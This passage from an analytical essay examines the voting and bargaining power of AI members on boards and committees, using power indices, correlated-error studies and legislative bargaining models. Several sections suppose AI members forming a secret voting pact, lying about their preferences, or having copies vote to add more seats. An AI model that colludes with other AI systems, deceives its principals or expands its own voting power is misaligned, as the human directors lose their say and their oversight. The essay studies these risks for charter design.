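| Seven people and an AI that votes with the chair, who breaks ties | 0.781 | 0.156 | 0.429 | 0.095 |

The two measures give different results on whether an AI that votes independently reduces the six people's power, but they give the same result if the AI always votes with the chair. In that case, the chair has twice as much power as on a board of just the six people, and each of the other directors has a fifth less.

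The chair gains voting power even from partial control of the AI member. If the AI member follows the chair on a fraction p of motions and votes separately on the rest, the chair's Banzhaf measure is 0.3125 × (1 + p). If the AI follows the chair half the time, the chair's measure rises from 0.3125 to 0.469.

It would be hard to estimate p from a voting record, because two members who read the same papers may reach the same conclusion without either controlling the other. The chair's power over the AI depends on whether its vote would have changed if his had. On a board that is nearly always unanimous, SKAI's agreement with the prime minister is no evidence that he controls it. A better test would be to run the same system on the same papers with and without the chair's view.

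### Are the assumptions reasonable?

The Banzhaf calculation treats each member's vote as an independent coin toss. If seven members voted that way, all seven would support a given item once in 128 times, but all seven members of Samruk-Kazyna's board have reportedly supported practically every item since SKAI joined.

The finding that a seventh seat does not reduce the six people's voting power depends on the assumption that yes and no votes are equally likely. Suppose instead that each member, including the AI, has a 90 per cent chance of supporting any motion. On a board of six people, each is pivotal about 7.3 per cent of the time. Adding the AI member lowers this to about 1.5 per cent, because a director's vote now matters only when exactly three of the other six oppose the motion, which is rare. On a board that approves almost everything, a director's main power is to help block a bad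 proposal, and an AI member that also approves almost everything makes this harder.

The Shapley-Shubik index partly answers this problem. It equals a member's average chance of being pivotal when each motion has its own probability of support, the same for every member, and all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally likely. For the board of seven, the average is 1/7. Votes are then not fully independent, because every member is more likely to support a popular motion. But half of all motions would still have less than an even chance of getting each member's vote, which doesn't fit a board whose committees and managers have already prepared most of the proposals.

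Neither formula accounts for what members want. As Mash and colleagues note, both imply that any coalition might form. After the British election of 2010, the Conservatives had 307 seats, Labour 258 and the Liberal Democrats 57. The Conservatives could reach a majority with either of the other two, so UPC's slides give Labour and the Liberal Democrats the same Shapley-Shubik index. But the Liberal Democrats joined the government and Labour went into opposition. The index correctly reflects the seat numbers but not the political distance between Labour and the Conservatives, which made a coalition between them very unlikely.

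Preferences can matter just as much on a board. Suppose six directors are willing to spend up to $10 million, $20 million, and so on up to $60 million on a new factory. Four must agree, so the most expensive factory that can pass costs $30 million. If an AI member with a limit of $5 million joins, the maximum stays at $30 million. If its limit is $35 million, that becomes the new maximum. If its limit is $100 million, the maximum rises only to $40 million, because the AI still needs three human supporters. The AI member's Banzhaf measure is 0.3125 in all three cases, but its effect on the maximum ranges from nothing to $10 million. Someone predicting the board's decision should therefore look at the members' limits and ignore the index.

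Defenders of power indices can reply that the indices are meant to measure how much power a voting rule gives each seat, not to predict particular decisions. A voting rule usually lasts longer than any set of preferences. Samruk-Kazyna's board changed five times between September 2025 and April 2026, so a forecast based on its members' views in September would soon have been out of date. Someone writing a charter doesn't know who will sit on the board in five years or what they will disagree about, and can reasonably treat all the members alike. The chair's casting vote, for instance, doubles the chair's Banzhaf measure whoever the chair is.

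I think this reply works for comparing rules, but it is weaker for an AI seat than for a human one.

The charter's drafters may not know who the future directors will be, but they know who will supply the AI system and who will be able to change its instructions. If the chair will control the system, they should count its vote as the chair's and put the chair's voting power at 0.625 instead of 0.3125. They can also test the system before giving it a seat by running it on old proposals and recording how often it votes yes. For SKAI, those proposals would have to come from outside the fund's archive, because the system has already received that archive.

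## What happens when several AI members vote alike

When a body has several AI members, their power depends on both who controls them and how often they vote alike. If three AI members on a board of nine always vote alike, each human member has little more than half the voting power they would have if the AI members voted independently.

### Six people and three AI members

Suppose a board has six people and three AI members, each with one vote, and that a motion needs five votes. If all nine vote independently, a member is pivotal when exactly four of the other eight vote yes. This happens in 70 of the 256 possible voting patterns, so each member has a Banzhaf measure of 0.273.

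If the three AI members always agree, they form a bloc with three votes. The bloc is pivotal when two, three or four of the six people vote yes, which happens in 50 of 64 patterns (0.781). A person is pivotal when the bloc and exactly one of the other five people vote yes, or when the bloc votes no and exactly four of the other five vote yes. This happens in 10 of 64 patterns (0.156). The bloc's Shapley-Shubik index is 3/7, although it has only a third of the votes.

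A motion that the bloc supports needs votes from two of the six people, while one that it opposes needs five. On a board of the six people alone, each person would have a measure of 0.3125. Adding three AI members that vote separately lowers that measure slightly, but adding three that always agree halves it.

Partial agreement has a smaller effect. In one model of it, a common source, such as shared training or an instruction, determines all three AI votes on some motions, and the AI members vote separately on the rest.

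| How the AI members vote | Banzhaf measure of the votes that move together | Each person, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| All three separately | none move together | 0.273 |
| Two always agree, the third votes separately | 0.547 | 0.234 |
| A common source settles all three votes on half of the motions | 0.391 | 0.215 |
| All three always agree | 0.781 | 0.156 |

The common source has as much power as one human member once it determines how the AI members vote on about 30 per cent of the motions. Any two AI members would then agree 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they voted by independent coin tosses. In a record of 20 or 30 votes, that difference would be hard to tell from chance.

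Whether anybody can use this power depends on why the AI members agree. They may run on similar models, answer to the same principal, or have made a deal to vote together.

### Similar models

Members that run on the same model will often draw the same conclusion from the same documents, and members on different models may too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this on multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions just by being right. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

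Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and architectures differed. A board that buys its AI members from three leading suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

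Models can share more errors than random choice would produce because some wrong answers are tempting, and these would attract people as well. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they estimated how often the two should share a wrong answer, based on how often the other 36 models shared wrong answers on the same questions. On average, pairs still shared more errors than expected.

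Tieman and Markou also compared the models' prose by testing how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Pairs whose writing shared the least structure had about half as much excess agreement on errors as the most similar pairs. A board could use a test like this to choose AI members that differ, but the researchers did not examine whether that would improve a group's decisions.

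The models' confidence doesn't help much in spotting these errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all gave wrong answers to six of 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they tended to be highly confident. The sample is too small to say how common this is.

Kim and colleagues also studied a task that is closer to voting on a board motion than answering exam questions is. They had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors relative to human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings. If a person rated a CV too generously, every model would look too harsh on that CV.

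### What shared errors do to a majority

A common argument for larger committees assumes that their members make independent errors. The Condorcet jury theorem, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it, concerns an odd number of voters choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of being right, p is greater than one half, and the votes are independent. The theorem says that the probability of a correct majority increases with the number of voters and approaches 1 as that number grows without limit. For M voters, the probability is

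P = Σ C(M, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k from (M + 1)/2 to M, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from M.

If each of the nine board members is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90.1 per cent of the time. If the three AI members always give the same answer, this falls to 81.8 per cent, because the second and third AI members add no information but triple the weight of one opinion. A board of the six people and one AI member would be right 87.4 per cent of the time, and the six people alone would be right 83.7 per cent of the time if a tied vote counts as right half the time.

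Giving an opinion extra weight can help if the opinion is accurate enough. If the AI members are right 90 per cent of the time and the people 70 per cent, a board with three identical AI members is right 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 91.1 per cent for a board with one AI member. With three independent AI members of the same accuracy, the board would be right 96.7 per cent of the time.

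A bloc also makes the margin of a vote misleading. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) states that if voters are independent and each is right with probability p, a majority with a lead of d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ). With 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 93.8 per cent of the time overall, but only 84.5 per cent of the time after an 8–6 split. By the same formula, a 6–3 vote on the board of nine should be right 92.7 per cent of the time. But if the six are three people and the AI bloc, the people have split three to three and cancel out, leaving only the bloc's single opinion, which is right 70 per cent of the time.

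*Odds Law* (2026) gives a rule of thumb: if the correlation between any two votes is γ, a committee of n members is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is worth about ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine language models labelling 1,000 items were worth about two independent votes. To avoid mistaking the effect of difficult items for dependence, the study compared the models' majority with that of simulated judges who made the same kinds of error at each level of difficulty but voted independently.

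*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. This gap doesn't prove that their errors were correlated, since weak members can outvote a strong one even if they all err independently. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a committee would not have known which one to follow.

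Extra votes can be useful even when they come from the same model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that used one model to pick out members of the public in recordings of city council meetings. Each received different examples or context, and their majority was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any of them alone. A board could give its AI members different documents, though it would then have to decide who gets which. It could also adjust the quota. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 models on four tasks to choose how many votes a committee should require, given the harm that wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting something would do.

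The jury theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, and many board decisions don't have one. A bloc has the same voting power whether or not there is a correct answer.

### One principal behind several votes

AI members that run on quite different models will still vote alike if one principal tells them how to vote. An outsider who controls all three AI members on the board of nine has a Banzhaf measure of 0.781 without holding a seat. If the principal is one of the six directors, that director has four of the nine votes and a measure of 0.938, while each of the other five has 0.063. The director can pass any motion with one supporter, and the others can pass a motion without the director only if all five agree.

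A principal who wants power has no reason to turn down control of another AI seat. Each vote the principal takes over adds that vote's Banzhaf measure to the principal's own. Rey and Rothe (2014), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games Is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, note that a member never loses power on the Shapley-Shubik index either by taking over another member's votes.

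In company elections, one source can influence many votes. Asset managers vote at annual meetings on behalf of the clients whose shares they manage, and many have relied on proxy advisers, mainly ISS and Glass Lewis, to research the proposals and recommend how to vote. In January 2026, J.P. Morgan's asset-management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion (Torrenzano, 2026, *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*), cut ties with both firms. An internal memo quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* announced an in-house AI tool called Proxy IQ, which analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings.

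J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (April 2026) describes a voting process run by people, although The Business Times' headline *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* could suggest that the AI casts the votes. A staff proxy administrator is responsible for the votes, together with research and portfolio teams, and outside services still administer the voting instructions. As the memo describes it, Proxy IQ has an advisory role, providing data that portfolio managers use to guide their votes.

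An adviser can still make votes more alike. J.P. Morgan Asset Management lets its portfolio teams vote differently on shares in the same company, but a team that does so must document its reasons and confirm that it has no material conflict of interest. If every team starts from the same Proxy IQ analysis, fewer may think a different vote is worth the extra work. Comparing the number of split votes before and after January 2026 would help show whether this has happened.

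Proxy advisers are a precedent for AI members that vote alike. Brian Daly, who heads the division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that deals with investment advisers, complains in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026) that proxy advisers' recommendations "can effectively become industry-wide fiats", although the advisers don't have to own any shares. If many managers follow one adviser at the same company's meeting, they vote as a bloc, much as AI members running on one model do. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Investment Management Director Questions ‘Vote-All’ Proxy Practices* considers whether the SEC might treat an adviser's clients as a group, and predicts that the industry would challenge such a rule.

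In-house AI could break up these blocs, because each manager would have its own system and instructions. It could also recreate them less visibly if most of the systems ran on the same few models. Daly is open to the use of AI to review ballots. But according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026), he said models that can carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment.

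### AI members that make a pact

AI members with different models and different principals could still agree to vote together. Suppose the three on the board of nine vote among themselves before each meeting and then all follow their majority. Each of them decides the pact's position when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. Each AI member's measure is then half of the pact's 0.781, or 0.391, up from 0.273 without the pact. Each person's measure falls to 0.156.

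The people can respond with a pact of their own. If three of them do, each of the nine members has a measure of 0.25, including the three people outside both pacts. The AI members' advantage therefore lasts only while the people are unaware of the pact or unable to organise their own. Politicians have long formed party groups for the same reason.

It is less clear whether AI systems would keep such a pact. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 episodes in which agents sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. The mixed version had six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. In each round, an agent could switch teams or work alone. The episode ended when no agent chose to move, an outcome called Nash stability, or after 30 rounds.

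With ordinary instructions, 41.8 per cent of episodes ended in a stable arrangement. Asking the agents to reason step by step raised this to 58.4 per cent, and asking them to compare the teams' abilities, gaps and coordination costs raised it to 73.2 per cent. With those last instructions, all-GPT-4 and all-Claude groups were more stable than mixed groups, at 78.5 and 81.2 per cent, but all-Llama groups were less stable, at 62.3 per cent. These differences follow how consistently the agents answered when asked the same question again, so they don't show that agents prefer partners running on the same model.

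The study's payoffs make its results harder to interpret. A team's value is the average of its best scores in three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members, and the members split it equally. With the skill scores that Guo and colleagues list, an agent earns between 0.51 and 0.57 working alone, but at most 0.19 in a pair. Agents in larger teams earn even less. The only stable arrangement under this formula is therefore six agents working alone. The researchers tested stability by asking agents whether they wanted to move, so the percentages show how often agents were content to stay, even when they would have earned more by leaving.

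The experiment has further limits as evidence about mixed bodies. It had no human participants, and the agents could not offer each other anything. Agents voted only within their own teams, where the majority decided the team's answer to a question. Guo and colleagues also assumed that agents reported their preferences truthfully, but a member of a secret voting pact might have good reason to lie. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

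### Favouring other AI members' proposals

AI members might also favour each other's proposals without agreeing to. The nearest evidence comes from part of the study by Kim and colleagues, which used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, most of all those from the same company. Shared mistakes can explain this without any loyalty, because the grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake.

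Similarly, if an AI board member drafts a budget that underestimates the cost of a building, another AI member with the same blind spot may support it, while a director who has managed construction projects would object. The grading study also found that the grader marked stronger models down wherever they were right and it was wrong, so an AI member might oppose a good proposal from a more capable system.

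Grading exam answers is very different from voting on proposals. A direct test would give AI members the same proposals, attributing each sometimes to a person and sometimes to an AI system. If support rose with the AI label, the AI members would be favouring other AI systems because they are AI systems. If it rose only when a similar model had actually written the text, whatever the label, shared habits of reasoning would be the likelier cause.

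### Copies and false names

If each copy of an AI system counts as a voter, anyone who can copy the system can add votes. The table shows a board that decides by simple majority and has six human members and a growing number of identical AI members that always vote the same way.

| Copies | Votes needed to pass | Human supporters the copies need | Copies together, Banzhaf | Each person, Banzhaf |
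|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.781 | 0.156 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.969 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Seven copies that vote alike hold a majority of the thirteen votes, so the six people have no power. Someone who wanted to add people to the board would have to find them and persuade them to vote the right way, but adding a copy costs only the computing needed to run it. The copies need not look alike, since the 70 AI voters in the study by Zhao and colleagues each had their own specialism. If the number of seats is fixed, nobody can add copies without first proposing more seats, but the copies already on the board can vote on that proposal.

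In a DAO, a member cannot create votes this way, but it can split its tokens among several accounts. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) studies how such splitting affects voting power, using the Shapley-Shubik index and a version of the Banzhaf index scaled so that members' shares add up to 1.

When three members have two votes each, each has a third of the power. If one of them splits into two accounts with one vote each, the effect on its power depends on the quota. With a quota of 6, everyone must agree both before and after the split, so the four accounts have equal power and the splitter's total share rises to half. With a quota of 5, the two large members need only one of the small accounts, and the splitter's total share falls to a quarter on the Banzhaf index and a sixth on the Shapley-Shubik index. With a quota of 4, its total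 share stays at a third.

Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting into two accounts can at most double a member's share on either index, while the possible loss grows with the number of members. Determining whether a profitable split exists is computationally hard in general, but not when the numbers of votes are small. Holders of large, uneven amounts of tokens might therefore struggle to find a profitable split, while a member of a small committee could look for one by hand.

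These gains are easy to misread because both indices treat the two accounts as separate members. A member who splits into two accounts and always votes the same way with both can pass and block exactly the same motions as before. Splitting helps only if something else depends on the number of accounts or on their measured power. Aziz and colleagues consider groups that divide their earnings according to a power index. Splitting would also help in a DAO that required support from a minimum number of accounts.

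A member that openly owns several votes can also have more power than its share of the votes, as with the AI bloc's 3/7. In *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz prove that the ratio between the combined power of members with several votes and their share of the votes has a small fixed limit when power is measured by the Shapley-Shubik index, but no limit when it is measured by the Banzhaf index. Calculating this ratio requires knowing which votes belong to the same member. That may be impossible in open, anonymous online bodies, where Aziz and colleagues consider false names virtually undetectable.

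## How members bargain over the division of a gain

What a member can get in return for its vote depends on the voting rule and on what each member expects if an offer fails, so voting power alone does not determine it. In the standard model of this kind of bargaining, when all members have equal voting power, an AI member that is more patient than its human colleagues gets less than they do under majority rule and several times as much as they do under unanimity.

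### The Baron-Ferejohn model

The model comes from Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, who studied legislators trying to serve their own districts. Suppose a DAO's grants committee has five members, each with a project of their own, and $100,000 to divide among the projects. Bargaining goes in rounds:

1. The committee draws one member at random to be the proposer. Each member has the same chance.
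2. The proposer offers a division of the money.
3. All the members vote. If at least three accept, counting the proposer, everyone receives the offered share and the bargaining ends.
4. If the offer fails, the committee draws again, but the money is now worth less to the members by a factor d, the discount factor. With d = 0.9, an agreement on $100,000 in the next round is worth $90,000 today.

Theorists usually look for an equilibrium, in which no member could do better by changing only its own behaviour. They also assume that members act the same way in every round, whatever offers have failed before. Under these assumptions n identical members each expect 1/n of the money before the draw. Someone who rejects an offer can expect 1/n in the next round, which is worth d/n now, so d/n is the lowest share that a member will accept. When n is odd, the proposer needs (n − 1)/2 more votes. It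 pays d/n for each of them, gives the other members nothing, and keeps

1 − d(n − 1)/(2n)

On the grants committee, a vote costs 0.18 of the money. The proposer buys two votes for 0.36 and keeps 0.64, or $64,000. The first offer passes, and the other two members get nothing. Each member proposes a fifth of the time and is paid for its vote two-fifths of the time, so its expected share is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.2, as assumed. If the committee needed unanimity, the proposer would have to buy four votes and would keep 0.28.

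These figures assume that members can't amend the offer. If they can, the proposer's advantage is smaller, according to Squintani's university lecture notes, *Models of Elections*. But Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, find that bargaining with amendments tends to take longer and produce less equal divisions than Baron and Ferejohn originally predicted.

In this model, a member who can vote but never propose expects to receive nothing. A proposer will offer it at most d times the share it expects from the next round, because that is enough to win its vote. If it expected a share V, then V could be no more than dV, which is possible only if V is zero. So if SKAI's seat carries only the right to give opinions and vote, SKAI has no bargaining power despite its full voting power.

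Some members may also become the proposer more easily than others. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2024), in *Orchestrating Organizational Politics*, replace the random draw with a contest in which members improve their chances through effort, and they give DAOs as one setting. An AI member that could draft good proposals with little effort might win such a contest more often than its colleagues.

### A patient AI member

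Patience helps in bargaining between two parties because the less patient side loses more from delay. An AI member may have an advantage because it doesn't tire of meetings and has no other job to get back to, but its principal may be in a hurry and can tell it to settle quickly.

Suppose a committee has one AI member with a discount factor of 0.95 and two people with discount factors of 0.8. Each member is equally likely to be the proposer, and a proposal needs two votes to pass. If all three expected a third of the money in the next round, the AI member would accept a share of 0.95/3 = 0.317 now, and a person would accept 0.8/3 = 0.267. Each person would therefore choose the other person as a partner. But an AI member that was never chosen would receive money only when it proposed. It would expect less from the next round and so accept less now, until it would accept less than a person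 and people began to choose it again.

In equilibrium the two prices are therefore equal. Let A be the AI member's expected share and H each person's. Then

0.95A = 0.8H and A + 2H = 1

which gives A = 0.296 and H = 0.352. Every vote costs 0.281. A human proposer chooses the AI member about 30 per cent of the time and the other person about 70 per cent, while an AI proposer chooses either person with equal probability.

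Kawamori (2005), in *Players' Patience and Equilibrium Payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn Model*, proves the general result that if members are patient enough, have similar chances of proposing and do not need unanimity, each member's expected share is inversely proportional to its own discount factor, whatever the size of the quota. Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, points out that a member must be offered more for its vote as its expected share falls. If the AI member had started with the same discount factor as the people, 0.8, its extra patience would have raised the share it must be offered for its vote from 0.267 to 0.281. Its expected share would have fallen from 0.333 to 0.296, because the larger offers don't make up for being left out more often.

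Under unanimity nobody can be left out. Each member receives at least the price of its vote in any agreement, and the proposer also keeps the surplus S that remains after paying all three prices. Since each member proposes a third of the time,

A = 0.95A + S/3 and H = 0.8H + S/3

so 0.05A = 0.2H, and the AI member expects four times as much as each person. The shares are 0.667 and 0.167. The same method gives the figures for a board of six people and one AI member with the same discount factors.

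| Members | Votes needed | AI member expects | Each person expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI and two people | 2 of 3 | 0.296 | 0.352 |
| One AI and two people | 3 of 3 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| One AI and six people | 4, 5 or 6 of 7 | 0.123 | 0.146 |
| One AI and six people | 7 of 7 | 0.400 | 0.100 |

On the larger board, raising the quota from four to six leaves the expected shares unchanged, but raising it from six to seven more than triples the AI member's share. Someone drafting a charter might require unanimity to give every human director a veto. If the AI member is the most patient, this rule also gives it the largest share of whatever the board divides.

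### Predicting the lowest acceptable offer

In the basic model, everyone knows what everyone else will accept, but in a real meeting the proposer has to guess. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) considers a proposer in a group of three who knows almost nothing about the least each of the other two members will accept. Any minimum between zero and some upper bound, which is at least half the money, seems equally likely. If the proposer expects a share r after a rejection, the best offer gives (1 − r)/2 to one member and nothing to the other. A proposer who expects nothing after a rejection therefore offers one member half the money, and one who expects 0.2 offers 0.4.

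In a simple case, knowing the smallest share each partner would accept more than doubles what a proposer can expect to keep. Suppose the proposer needs one of two partners, their limits are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a rejection leaves the proposer with nothing. A proposer who has to guess does best by offering half to one partner, which succeeds half the time and gives an expected share of 0.25. A proposer who knew both limits would approach the partner with the lower one, give up a third on average, and keep 0.667. Real members are seldom so unpredictable, so the gain from better predictions would usually be smaller.

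This skill helps mostly when a member is proposing. An AI member may itself be easy to predict, especially if colleagues can test offers on a copy of it. They will often include it and give it a small share if they find that it accepts very little, but they can leave it out if they find that it insists on a large one.

Knowing who will propose next has a similar effect. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are dividing a sum by majority vote, delay doesn't reduce its value, and nobody gets anything if the last round fails. Whoever proposes in the last round can take everything, because the others gain nothing by refusing. If Bob proposes in the round before and everyone knows that Carol will be next, Alice would gain nothing by waiting, so Bob can get her vote for a token amount and keep the rest. Carol gets nothing, because Bob would have to offer her the whole sum to win her vote. If nobody knew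 who would propose next, Alice and Carol could each expect a third, and Bob would have to offer one of them that much.

If the members of a mixed body take turns proposing in a fixed order, the body could exclude its AI member in this way in the round before the AI member's turn.

### Refusing anything less

A member can also try to raise its share by binding itself to refuse low offers. Suppose all three members of a committee have a discount factor of 0.9, and everyone knows that the AI member will refuse anything below half. Under unanimity, a person who proposes has to give the AI member 0.5, and the AI member keeps 0.571 when it proposes. Its expected share rises from 0.333 to 0.524. Under majority rule, a person who proposes gives the other person 0.353 for their vote and gives the AI member nothing. The AI member receives a share only when it proposes, so its expected share falls to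 0.216.

A member's threat to refuse a division works only if the other members believe it. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) traces this idea to Thomas Schelling. One of Schelling's examples was sending a delegate with a limited mandate that the other side can see. An AI member with published instructions would be a delegate of this kind. But if its principal can rewrite the instructions quickly, colleagues may reject its demand and wait for a new version. SKAI's instructions are not public, so its threat to refuse would be hard to check.

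Human members can make such threats too. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, every member may declare a minimum share before each round, and each declaration binds with a certain probability. Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which members demand so much that they can reach a deal only if at most one declaration binds. If declarations are unlikely enough to bind, every equilibrium of the type Miettinen and Vanberg study involves delay. Under any other rule, even one that lets a proposal pass with one member against it, there is no delay, because a proposer leaves out the members who demand the most and so members compete to demand less.

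Members may also refuse an offer to look strong. Piazolo and Vanberg (2025), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, study members who know what they would get if talks failed, while the proposer does not. Under unanimity, members want the proposer to believe that they have a good alternative, because the proposer must then offer more for their votes. An AI member could not bluff this way if both its principal and a colleague could read its real alternative in its instructions.

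### How people divide money in experiments

People broadly behave as these models predict. Miettinen and Vanberg cite an experiment by Miller, Montero and Vanberg as evidence that proposers exclude partners who would need a larger share to agree. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg found that individuals were more likely to reject offers under unanimity than under majority rule, which led to more costly delay. The exact shares people agree on fit the models less well. When Christiansen, Georganas and Kagel (2011) had people bargain over both a policy and private benefits, an equal split between coalition partners described the results better than the equilibrium did.

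Agranov and colleagues tested when people stop exploiting weak partners. Groups of three students divided points worth money by majority vote, in games of one, two or three rounds. A partner was weak if they could expect less than the other possible partner if the offer failed. The students attended the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) or the University of California, Irvine, and each game had 33 to 57 participants at each university. They played 15 or 20 times in changing groups, and the main analysis uses only the second half of those games.

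The design kept the proposer's theoretical strength almost constant while changing how far ahead the students had to think. In the one-round game, a failed offer gave 5 per cent of the points to the proposer, 5 per cent to one partner and 90 per cent to the other, so the partner with 5 per cent was obviously the weak one. In the two-round game, the student with 90 per cent in reserve was the weak one, because the second proposer would want to win the first proposer's vote with a small share and leave that student with nothing. In the three-round game, nobody had anything in reserve, and students in the version shown below learned one round ahead who would propose next.

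The table covers three-round games in which the first two proposers were different people. An offer counts as equal if the shares within the proposed coalition of two or three people differed by no more than 5 per cent of the points.

| University and game | Proposer's share in equilibrium | Offers that were equal | Best share to demand, given how students voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech, one round | 95% | 15% | 76% |
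| Caltech, two rounds | 100% | 25% | 69% |
| Caltech, three rounds | 100% | 60% | 53% |
| Irvine, one round | 95% | 14% | 73% |
| Irvine, two rounds | 100% | 51% | 59% |
| Irvine, three rounds | 100% | 83% | 51% |

Proposers often misjudged who was weak. In the two-round game at Irvine, almost two-thirds of the offers to a single partner went to the stronger one. But the move towards equal splits was mostly a sensible response to the voters. Unequal offers lost many votes in three-round games, though in one-round games inequality had no detectable effect on votes once Agranov and colleagues controlled for the voter's own share and strength.

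The researchers' estimates for Irvine show the size of this change. They imply that if a proposer offered a weak partner a quarter of the points and kept the rest, the partner would accept about 86 per cent of the time in the one-round game and about 2 per cent in the three-round game. For an offer of half, the figures are 99 and 76 per cent.

Agranov and colleagues conclude that students turned to fairness because they could not work out how strong their bargaining positions were, not because they generally disliked inequality. Even in the three-round games, many proposers split the points equally with one partner and gave the third person nothing. The pattern was weaker, but still present, among students with greater mathematical skill.

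This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the exact equilibrium to predict bargaining in a mixed body. An AI member that demanded almost everything because its partner was weak in theory would lose many votes. Agranov and colleagues calculate that, in games where the next proposer was someone else, such demands would have earned 40 to 80 per cent as much as the best offer. An AI member that had learned from real votes would do better by offering an equal split, and would then behave much like a human proposer.

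The advantage of patience under unanimity is doubtful for the same reason. In the committee of three, the AI member expects 0.667 only because each person accepts 0.133 when the AI member proposes. If people insisted on a third each, the AI member would have to agree or wait. Under majority rule, if every proposer split the money equally with a partner chosen at random, all three would expect a third, and the AI member's patience would no longer lower its expected share. The experiment can't show how much patience matters, because the students lost nothing by waiting.

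People may also judge an offer differently when it comes from a machine, and testing this requires experiments with AI members. One experiment could give every voter an AI adviser that works out what would happen in later rounds. If the students split the gain equally because they were confused about their own bargaining strength, good advice should lead weak partners to accept less, making the divisions more unequal.

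## What experiments show about bargaining with AI members

An AI member might do better than its human colleagues because it predicts their votes well, or worse because they treat it less generously than they treat each other. Experiments have mostly studied these effects separately. The main experiment on how people treat an AI member did not include an AI. When researchers did let software bargain or vote with people, they either hid which moves came from a machine or did not report whether the players knew.

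### Predicting which offers people accept

In the game that Mash and colleagues designed, five players have between 1 and 9 votes each, and a coalition needs 10. A proposer who asks for more of the 100 points gets a larger share if every partner accepts, but is more likely to be refused.

To estimate how likely people were to accept a proposal, the researchers needed a measure of each player's strength that accounted for who was proposing. They started from the Deegan-Packel index, which treats all minimal winning coalitions as equally likely and divides each coalition's gain equally among its members. In the earlier example of three players with 8, 2 and 3 votes and a quota of 10, the minimal winning coalitions are 8 with 2 and 8 with 3, so the index gives the large player 1/2 and each small player 1/4.

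The extended Deegan-Packel index counts only winning coalitions that include the proposer and would fail if they lost any other member. It divides the gain in proportion to votes. When player p proposes, player i's index is

EDPᵢ,ₚ = (1/|Wₚ|) × Σ r × wᵢ/w(S)

Here Wₚ is the set of coalitions that count, |Wₚ| is the number of coalitions in that set, r is the gain, wᵢ is the number of votes player i has, and w(S) is the total votes of coalition S. The sum runs over the coalitions in Wₚ that include i.

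If the player with 2 votes proposes, only its coalition with the large player counts. The large player has 8 of that coalition's 10 votes, so with a gain of 1 the index gives it 0.8, the proposer 0.2 and the third player nothing. If the player with 3 votes proposes, the large player gets 8/11, or 0.727, and the proposer gets 0.273. If the large player proposes, it can choose either partner, and the average payoffs across the two coalitions are 0.764 for the large player, 0.1 for the player with 2 votes and 0.136 for the player with 3.

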